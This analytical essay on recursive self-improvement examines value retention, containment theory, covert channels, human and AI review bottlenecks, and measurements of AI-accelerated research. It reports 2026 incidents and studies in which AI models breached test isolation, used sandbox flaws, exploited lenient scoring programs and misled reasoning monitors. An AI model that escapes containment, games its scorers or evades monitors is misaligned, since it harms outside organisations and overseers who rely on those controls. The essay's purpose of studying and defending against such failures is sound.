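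The experiment most relevant to self-modification added a further round of training. Kutasov and colleagues taught several versions of a smaller model about the constitution, using documents written for the purpose, and then trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The improvement from the documents lasted through this later training. But the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a later round rewarded only success at coding or research, as a self-improvement loop might. The researchers say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that encourage cheating.

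Anthropic's later assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), was less hopeful. In it, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, in which the most obvious of many methods worked badly. A few methods carried over well on the tests available, but that doesn't show that methods usually do.

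Kutasov and colleagues had seen signs of the same narrowness. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers about what it believed and what "Claude" believed. Some of what training teaches may therefore apply only to a character the model plays, and a successor could keep the character while behaving differently outside it. To find out whether a successor has kept its values, developers need to test it under unfamiliar names, instructions and tasks. Even then they could miss something. Vo and colleagues would have done so if they had tested their tenth-generation models only without a system prompt.

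## What containment can and cannot hold

If developers can't tell whether a new version has kept its values, they can still limit the harm it could do. Containment restricts what a running system can reach or affect, whatever its goals are. Self-improving systems are hard to contain because people build AI systems to use their output, and the output of a self-improving system is another system.

### Lampson's confinement problem

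*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. Some leaks are easy to foresee, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read later. Less obviously, the program could encode data in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program running at the same time could read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson called paths like this last one covert channels because nobody intended them to carry information. They may be slow, but a suitable code can get a message through however small the effect is.

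Forbidding a program to call any other program would stop it from leaking, but Lampson found this rule "quite impractical". Even ordinary file access goes through the supervisor, the part of the operating system that allocates the machine's resources. Lampson therefore let a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and it has to block every possible leak.

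Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. This is the main reason to keep the core small. Ten components that can all affect one another form 45 pairs to examine, while a hundred form 4,950. Even a core as small as the seL4 kernel took years of work to prove correct.

Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, but a self-improving system works by carrying changes forward. Confinement also prevents only leaks. For a program that does its job badly, Lampson saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program itself.

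### A container for testing unknown systems

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, extended the problem to general AI systems that might be more intelligent than the people testing them. Besides stopping leaks, their container must do four things that unplugging the network cable does not achieve: protect the logs from tampering, restore the hardware to its original state after each test, keep parallel tests from exchanging information, and let researchers repeat a run exactly.

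*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) also recommends tripwires, which are checks that halt the system when something looks wrong. The system must not be able to remove these checks or study them closely. One suggested tripwire detects self-modification. That would suit a system that is supposed to stay the same, but in a self-improvement loop it would go off at every intended change. It would need some way to tell permitted changes from the rest, which is what the gate is for.

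The 2017 paper presents containment as a way for researchers to test a system safely until it has better protections of its own, such as a willingness to accept correction, and not as a long-term solution. The 2016 paper points out that even this limited use is circular. Researchers learn whether a system is safe to test by testing it, and those tests may be dangerous too.

Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing product they examined had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. They therefore recommend several layers of containment, each of a different kind. But the layers, like separately written versions of a program, may not fail independently. A system that can find a new flaw in one is probably good at finding flaws in the others.

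### Three bits or a whole program

Layers of containment don't help much against harm that comes through the permitted output. Babcock and colleagues note that a system might gain control at a high level through its outputs without breaking the layers in between. Restricting the output is the obvious response, but it also makes the system less useful.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the trade-off. A choice among eight answers carries 3 bits, because 2^3 = 8, and developers can decide how they would respond to each answer before they ask the question. A 300-line code change with 40 characters per line would carry 12,000 bits even if it were compressed to one bit per character. There are 2^12,000 possible messages of that length, so developers can examine only the one the system selected, which is also a program they intend to run.

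A limit on each answer isn't enough if the system can answer many questions. After 4,000 choices among eight options, it has sent as many bits as the code change contains. Babcock and colleagues accept that multiple-choice answers would stop a system from talking its way out, but say that the restriction would make the system much less useful and harder to develop and study. They call this heavy containment. Light containment takes developers about as much effort as using a software library, and medium containment noticeably slows the system or its development. They expected light containment to be too weak for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. But in their 2017 paper they expected competition to rule out heavy containment, because any developer who used it would fall behind.

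Lampson suggested a less demanding way to handle covert channels, by accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. The protection this gives depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, leaking the 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, stored at 16 bits each, would take more than 3,800 years. Leaking the 12,000-bit program would take three hours and 20 minutes. A rate limit can therefore keep a large model from copying itself out, but it does little to stop a short message or a small piece of code.

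When developers approve a new version of a self-improving system and put it to use, its access also changes from what the container allows to whatever its job requires. Lampson's rule for programs that call one another suggests that a successor written by an untrusted system should stay in the container too, until someone has independent grounds for trusting it. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked this way, running every generation in a sandbox. This keeps the self-improvement loop contained, but developers still have to decide whether to use the best agent outside the sandbox.

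If a company lets a model write the software that will train, test or contain the next model, the contained system's output becomes part of the trusted core. A container could still reject all such output, since the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues rules out only containment that also permits every harmless action. But the system could not then contribute to its own improvement.

### How the boundary grows

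A small program can run on one machine with no connections, but a large AI model needs many machines that exchange data constantly. Babcock and colleagues warned that existing sandboxes weren't designed for this. Neural networks also run mostly on graphics processors, whose drivers are complicated and need direct access to the hardware. Developers therefore can't easily leave these drivers outside the core the way the seL4 team did with its own.

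Data, tools and network access enlarge the boundary further. Any storage that the system can write to and other programs can read is a possible way out. A coding agent may need to install packages, run strangers' programs and look up documentation. Each is reasonable on its own, but every connection adds software that must work correctly and settings that someone must get right.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) shows how fast this can happen inside a company. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. This access made its developers more productive. Anthropic treats the risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows with the model's abilities.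 If failures became ten times rarer but each did a hundred times more damage, the expected damage would rise tenfold.

### A core that the agent may not edit

Some developers of self-improving agents let most of the system change and keep only the part that grades it fixed. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes one such research agent, which works on problems whose answers a program can check. In October 2026, it produced four results in quantum information that beat the published records.

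The agent may edit what Ganesan calls the genome. This contains its prompts, its tools, its notes on what has worked, and the procedure of the meta agent that proposes edits. A fixed layer, the kernel, holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the archive, the spending limits and the gate. Anything that the agent might legitimately want to change belongs in the genome, and anything that would let it change its own grade belongs in the kernel. When the meta agent proposes an edit, the kernel does the following:

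1. It checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and that every kernel file is still identical, byte for byte.
2. It runs the edited system on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. It rejects the edit if the score on either set falls by more than 0.03, or if the edited system costs more than 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
3. If the score rises by more than 0.3, it treats the gain as an anomaly and leaves the decision to a person.

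The agents work in fresh sandboxes that contain no kernel code, hidden data or passwords and have no network access by default. The kernel records what the agents do, so it doesn't have to rely on their reports.

This is a sensible design for a trusted core, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. The gate evaluated only one set of changes that the system had written for itself, and rejected it on cost. All the discoveries came from the unmodified genome. Ganesan saw no attempts to escape or read the hidden data, but did not search the records systematically for them.

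The scoring was the weak point, as agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. They didn't have to leave the sandbox, because solutions with undeserved scores left through the permitted channel. The agent couldn't change the kernel, but Ganesan changed it by hand several times to fix bugs and add search strategies. Each change could have introduced a fault that the agent's gate would never examine.

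In the system's autonomous mode, agents also help build the core. An agent with network access chooses a problem and writes the program that will score the solutions. Three checks replace human approval. The kernel runs the scoring program on cases with known answers. Another agent looks for invalid solutions that the program accepts. After the search, a third agent checks the result without seeing the scoring program. In the first of three runs, these checks rejected a task because it cited an outdated record. In another run, the program ranked worse solutions above better ones. None of the checks detected this error, because they tested which solutions the program accepted, not how it ranked them. All three runs tied published records.

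### Tests that reached real systems

Ganesan's sandboxes had no network unless a task or phase needed one. Several tests at larger organisations went wrong in 2026 because of network access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that had built the tests.

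Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either. The review missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It believes none of the four incidents would have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended.

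These were configuration failures. The barrier that people believed was in place didn't exist, so the models didn't have to break through one. Developers can prevent such failures by checking what a test environment can reach before each run and monitoring its connections during it. But the checks become harder as the boundary grows, and somebody has to repeat them after every change to the environment.

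In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a milder case, an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. Engineers can repair a flaw once they know about it, but they can't know how many remain, and a model that is good at finding flaws may find the next one before they do.

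UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 belongs in neither group, because the testers deliberately gave the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Such access is no longer standard in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. It can make a test more realistic, but it also lets mistakes affect people outside the test.

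A correctly configured container without flaws would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents and OpenAI's, and a stricter access policy would have prevented UK AISI's, so none of these incidents shows that containment fails in principle. But even perfect containment has a limit in principle, because people can hold a new version for as long as they like without learning whether it is safe to release.

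The incidents also exposed a weakness in tripwires that rely on a model's reasoning. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It revised this view in September, finding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But the monitors designed to review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

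### What models do in a weak sandbox

O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something outside that would help with the task. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the study used 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. All the scenarios ran inside a hardened outer sandbox.

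The results depend on what counts as a failure. Anthropic counted separately how often a model crossed the containment boundary or tried to, how often it used what it found outside, and how often it did so without reasonable authorisation. 杨 reports that unauthorised use occurred in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. But the newest models still crossed the boundary, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

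When the team told models what kind of sandbox they were in, what its limits were, and to stop and report if they lacked permission, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%. The team then added a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check of each action before it ran. With all these measures, unauthorised use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models tested. By the 3/r rule, one run through 1,700 independent scenarios with no unauthorised use would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 570. A model may also behave better in a test it recognises than in real use.

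The sandboxes were deliberately weak for every model, so the fall in unauthorised use shows that the models had become more restrained, not that containment had improved. Anthropic hasn't fully established why the newer models behave better, though it suspects that training them to respect boundaries helped. Containment is useful largely because it doesn't rely on a system's goals, but this improvement does. If later rounds of self-improvement rewarded only task success, the restraint might fade, and safety would again depend on how well people had built and configured the sandbox.

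## Human review when changes arrive faster than people can check

At most companies, a person still has to approve a new version before it leaves its container. People can notice that a specification is wrong or that a test measures the wrong thing, which a proof checker can't do. But their time is limited, and a self-improving system can keep producing more changes for them to review.

### When proposals double and reviewers don't

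Suppose a team has 100 reviewer hours a week and receives 100 proposed changes a week, two of them faulty. If each change gets an hour of review, and an hour of review catches 90% of faulty changes, the team accepts one faulty change every five weeks on average.

If the number of proposals then doubled, the team could keep spending an hour on each change and let the rest wait. The queue would grow by 100 changes a week, and after ten weeks it would hold ten weeks of work. Review would be as careful as before, but the whole company could move only as fast as the team reviewed changes. Review would also get harder, because developers would keep building on changes that nobody had approved.

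Alternatively, the team could spend half an hour on each change. If every minute of review is equally likely to reveal a fault that is still there, the reviewers now miss 32% of faulty changes. There are also twice as many faulty changes to miss, so the number accepted rises more than sixfold. Further doublings make this worse:

| Changes per week | Time for each | Faulty changes missed | Faulty changes accepted per week |
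|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 minutes | 10% | 0.2 |
| 200 | 30 minutes | 32% | 1.3 |
| 400 | 15 minutes | 56% | 4.5 |
| 800 | 7.5 minutes | 75% | 12 |

The remaining option is to have an AI system read everything and pass only suspicious changes to people. Suppose it flags 80% of faulty changes and 10% of good ones. Out of 800 changes it flags about 91, so people can again spend an hour on each. The team then accepts about 4.5 faulty changes a week instead of 12. The AI reviewer never flags 3.2 of those, so spending more hours on the flagged changes would not catch them. If it flagged fewer than about 28% of faulty changes, people hurrying through all 800 would catch more.

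Hurried review can be hard to tell from careful review because both end with a person signing off. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) warns that people who only approve an AI system's steps may stop understanding those steps and carry on because the system argues that the steps are safe. He compares these people to a judge who decides on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and wonders whether the judge will ever go against the label.

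Companies also have a commercial reason to drop human review. Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, and 20 of them ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They described a future phase in which results improve when people stop overseeing the work. The pessimists among them expected companies to respond by removing people altogether.

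### Trusting the reviewer

Once an AI system does most of the reviewing, the evidence about each change is only as strong as the evidence that the reviewer is reliable. By the 3/r rule, developers can show that the reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 100 faulty changes if it catches every one of about 300 known faulty changes. They have to repeat this test whenever they update the reviewer. If the reviewer comes from the same self-improvement loop as the changes, an inherited fault might affect both a change and its review.

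Conitzer raises a similar problem with plans to have AI systems take over alignment research completely. Building the system that takes over would be the last alignment work people did, and he doubts they could do it well without a clearer idea of what might go wrong.

A reviewer that differs from the change's author can still help. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of faults will together miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same ones. If the second reviewer is a model from another company, the combined miss rate is probably between those two figures.

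A weaker reviewer is riskier. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had one model watch another for signs that it was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on its strength relative to the agent's, so a reviewer that works today may not work on the next generation of agents. Weaker reviewers are most useful where checking is much easier than doing the work, as with a formal proof or a sealed external audit that replays the games.

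Narrow reviewers can also save human time. A simple program can detect whether a change touches the gate, the logs or the network settings, as Ganesan's kernel does by comparing files byte by byte. If 5% of the 800 weekly changes touch these parts, people can spend two and a half hours on each of those 40. The other 760 would still need some kind of check, and passing tests may not be enough. In a small experiment reported by METR (2025), an agent's code often passed every test case but very rarely passed manual review. Models have improved a lot since then, so the size of that gap is out of date.

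### How much of the work AI does

Fortune's figure for the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes comes from the company's essay. Anthropic counted the lines merged into its production code in May 2026 and attributed more than 80% of them to Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because the tracking has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

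The volume of code matters more for review than the share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but also reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

A comment on a post by Kwa about the eightfold figure points out that if engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each line still needed as much of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that each line now gets much less human attention, unless coding used to take at least seven-eighths of engineers' time.

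Anthropic has partly adopted the third option. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Applied to old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so this is good evidence that AI review adds something to human review. It is much weaker evidence that AI review could replace human review, because the comparison leaves out the bugs that people caught and the AI reviewer would have missed.

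Anthropic also uses Claude to help measure Claude's progress. It reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, but a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says people still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

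In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models.

With a 46% success rate, people still have to find the 54 of every 100 results that failed. But the agents did best at monitoring training, which is itself a form of review. Companies will be tempted to hand that job to agents early, even though the agents still fail at about one in five such tasks.

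### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's researchers did the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times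 as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

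When AI development runs twice as fast, it advances as far during a three-month safety review as it used to in six months. A reviewer who still takes three months therefore finishes further behind.

Readers can't check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny adds that the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

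The explanation is plausible, because a detailed account of how to double the pace of research would be valuable to rivals. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement, much as a busy team has to trust its AI reviewer. METR at least had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

### Improvement as a set of separate services

One response is to organise the work so that people don't have to approve every change. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could recursively speed up its own development without any single agent rewriting itself. Research and development consists of many tasks, such as proposing designs, training models and testing them, and separate AI services could do each one. Drexler thought that strongly self-modifying agents would lose their practical value even as they became easier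 to build.

Under this arrangement, services can compete and check one another's work, and Drexler considered collusion between them fragile and easy to disrupt. He also argued that people can guide and monitor research without taking part in its central loop, so they needn't slow it down. They would concentrate on applications that affect the outside world, which raise different concerns from basic research.

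Today's AI companies partly fit this description. They develop models in many steps, and people control the main decisions. But at Anthropic the same family of models writes code, reviews it and judges whether coding sessions succeeded. These services are separate in name but may share weaknesses, so they check each other less than Drexler's model requires.

Keeping research systems separate from the outside world has also proved difficult. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) writes that about 1,200 internal agents reached the internet without authorisation in OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face. Drexler wrote that his approach reduces the problem of controlling general AI agents but doesn't solve it.

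### If research became fully automatic

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) considers what would happen if people were no longer involved in AI research and development at all. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They cite Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26% of its internal research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. People have already stopped following the individual steps of that work.

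Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, one company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, which they call r. If r is above 1, each increase in research capacity leads to enough progress to produce a larger increase, and if r is below 1, each increase is smaller than the one before.

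According to 董's report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites central estimates of r, a measure of returns to research, between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on three areas of AI research. If AI research were fully automated and such returns continued, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. During a three-month review at that pace, AI would advance as much as it now does in two and a half years.

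This is a projection, and the returns might not last. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists obstacles the researchers themselves acknowledge, including limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and the time it takes to train a model.

Most of their recommendations would add review capacity or reduce the need for it. Auditors would work inside AI companies, which would have to report how much of their research is automated and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions. Governments could limit how fast capabilities grow and prepare ways to shut down dangerous experiments. Some automated research would have to run on networks with no outside connection.

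But auditors are short of time too, just like company reviewers. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said people now need AI to monitor AI agents because human capacity alone is too limited.

### Where to draw the line

A speed limit or a stronger safeguard needs a definition of when it applies. Jackson addresses this in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. She separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. This makes sense because the same model can be fairly safe when it suggests code to an engineer and much riskier when it also trains and tests its successor.

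Configurations are hard to classify, however. Conitzer describes a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. Its members soon found that they had to decide what counted as recursive self-improvement, for instance whether a process qualifies if people only supply hardware or approve each step. A rule that applied only when no people were involved would be easy to avoid by keeping someone to click "approve". Field's interviewees noted that a precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits an uncertain risk less well.

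Anthropic's threshold still leaves a lot of room for judgement. In August the company told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

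In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

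On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis, which is sensible because if the best outside estimate of a speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3, a company that waited for a clear measurement could be well past the threshold before it got one.

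### What a delay buys

A company can also give its reviewers more time by slowing down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Axios covered the announcement in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

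Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. Amodei proposed that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days.

These steps would probably cause little delay overall. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This may be partly because smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the waiting period in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In that model, a 14-day wait after each new AI system delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous system, which is only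 slightly worse.

Critics have drawn different conclusions about what to do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless, and he thinks development should stop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

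These criticisms concern when superintelligence arrives. Even if a waiting period hardly changes the overall schedule, it could still help with review, because people would have 14 days to test a new model before it writes any code for its successor or reviews anyone else's code. Two weeks is short for finding rare failures, though.

### Why two rivals may both start

Amodei's company is slowing down slightly, but its competitors may not. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

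Conitzer uses game theory to work out when this pressure leads to a bad result. Two companies each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a company a benefit of 1. It also causes expected damage r to both companies, where r now stands for risk, not returns to research. If both start, the risks may add up to 2r. Or they may not add up at all, for example if self-improvement would end in disaster whoever started it. One company's results are then:

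| Assumption | Both start | Only this company starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, r = 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = 3/4 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = 3/2 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Risks don't add up, r = 3/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When the risk r is 1/4, both companies start and both gain. When r is 3/4, each company does better by starting, no matter what the other does, so both start and end up worse off than if neither had. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it occurs whenever the risks add up and r is between 1/2 and 1. When r is 3/2, a company loses more than it gains by starting, so neither starts.

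The last row differs only in whether the two companies' risks add together. A company should hold back if its rival does, but if the rival starts, the danger is there anyway and the company may as well take the benefit. It is therefore stable for both to hold back and also for both to start, even though each would prefer that neither did. Conitzer compares this to neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable. Each lights candles because the other does, although neither would risk it if they lived there alone.

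He suggests that companies might reach the bad outcome through habit, because they have always pushed ahead with less dangerous kinds of AI and expect each other to continue. He thinks the risks probably add up partly, rather than fully or not at all, but stresses that nobody understands them well enough to know.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement to slow down needs penalties, because a company gains by breaking its promise even if it is sure the rival will keep theirs. In the game in the last row, the agreement only needs to make each company confident enough that the rival will hold back. Starting gives a company −0.5 whatever the rival does, and holding back gives it −1.5 times the probability that the rival starts, so holding back is better as long as that probability is below one in three. With these payoffs, inspections wouldn't have to be perfect to keep both companies from starting.

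## What books, essays and news reports have told the public

How much governments and companies slow down depends partly on public opinion. Most people learn about self-improving AI from popular books, essays and news reports. These leave out most of the mathematics and experiments, and several draw stronger conclusions than the evidence allows.

### A 2011 essay on complexity

An early example is *Security and Complexity Issues Implicated in Strong Artificial Intelligence, an Introduction* (Akman, 2011), an essay on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. Akman argues that complexity makes a general AI system unpredictable and that people can directly control only its first version. Akman adds that people are biased and that a clever system could persuade them to remove its limits. The essay recommends working as carefully as rocket engineers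 do, but Akman thinks perfect security is an illusion.

Akman's argument about complexity starts with cellular automata, rows of cells in which a short rule sets each cell's next colour from the colours around it. Such rules can produce intricate patterns. The other example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Ordinary software is far more complex than either, so Akman concludes that it must be far less predictable, and general AI less predictable still.

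A program's size is a poor guide to how predictable it is, so that conclusion doesn't follow. The Fibonacci sequence has an exact formula for every term. The automaton Rule 110 fits in eight bits, but Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation, so no procedure can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. The seL4 kernel is far longer, yet its developers proved that it follows its specification. Programs with intricate output are hard to guess, but people can still test them. Anyone can run Rule 110, for example, to find out what a given starting pattern does in its first million steps.

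Akman's claim about the first version assumes that outside control ends once a system starts modifying itself. In today's loops, a gate can check every change, and people can stop the process between rounds. A reader who commented on the essay suggested similarly that agents could copy and change themselves, but their guidelines and a kill switch would have to stay the same. Akman's claim is more convincing for a capable agent that protects its goals from correction, and it would become more accurate if companies stopped checking new versions.

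Akman's worry about human judgement is reasonable, since hurried reviewers may well accept an AI system's own argument that a change is safe. But the essay takes five biases from Wikipedia, including loss aversion and the bandwagon effect, without showing how any of them would make a reviewer miss a fault. In the incidents of 2026, models reached outside systems through open connections or a software flaw, without having to persuade anyone to let them out.

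AI developers can learn from both the strengths and the failures of rocket engineering. Akman admires the field's precise calculations and its backup for every system. But on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main and backup navigation units ran the same software, and the same error shut down both. The software had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path. Backups help much less when they share a fault, and old evidence may not apply to a changed system.

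Akman's conclusion about perfect security is the best supported. It matches what statisticians found about testing, and even the seL4 proof depends on assumptions about the hardware. Akman is also right that the lesson is to reduce risk as far as possible.

Another commenter objected that a program gains neither knowledge nor computing power by modifying itself, so improvement has to come from new hardware or from learning. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its coding score without changing its underlying language model, so rewriting the code around a model can improve performance a lot. But it used test results to identify which versions worked, and in that sense it was learning from outside information.

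### Barrat's Busy Child

*Our Final Invention* (Barrat, 2013), a book by a documentary maker, opens with an imaginary AI system called the Busy Child. It rewrites its own program every few minutes, becoming 3% more intelligent each time. Its makers disconnect it from the internet, but within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person and is planning its escape.

The arithmetic is consistent. A system that starts at human level reaches a thousand times that level after 234 gains of 3%, or one rewrite every 12 minutes for two days. But this only works if the gains stay at 3%. If each gain were 1% smaller than the one before (3%, then 2.97%, and so on), the system would never pass about 20 times human level, and if each were 3% smaller, it would never pass 2.7 times.

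The time each rewrite takes also matters. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace of 80 rounds in two weeks, 234 rewrites would take about six weeks. If each round meant training a new model for three months, the same number would take nearly 60 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time per round rapidly approaches zero. Barrat's story requires rounds far shorter than those in current AI development, though it doesn't require growth that extreme.

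The Busy Child also measures its own progress with a catalogue of IQ tests. Guo and colleagues' Atari experiments show why such self-testing is unreliable, since some programs passed all their own tests while playing worse than random play.

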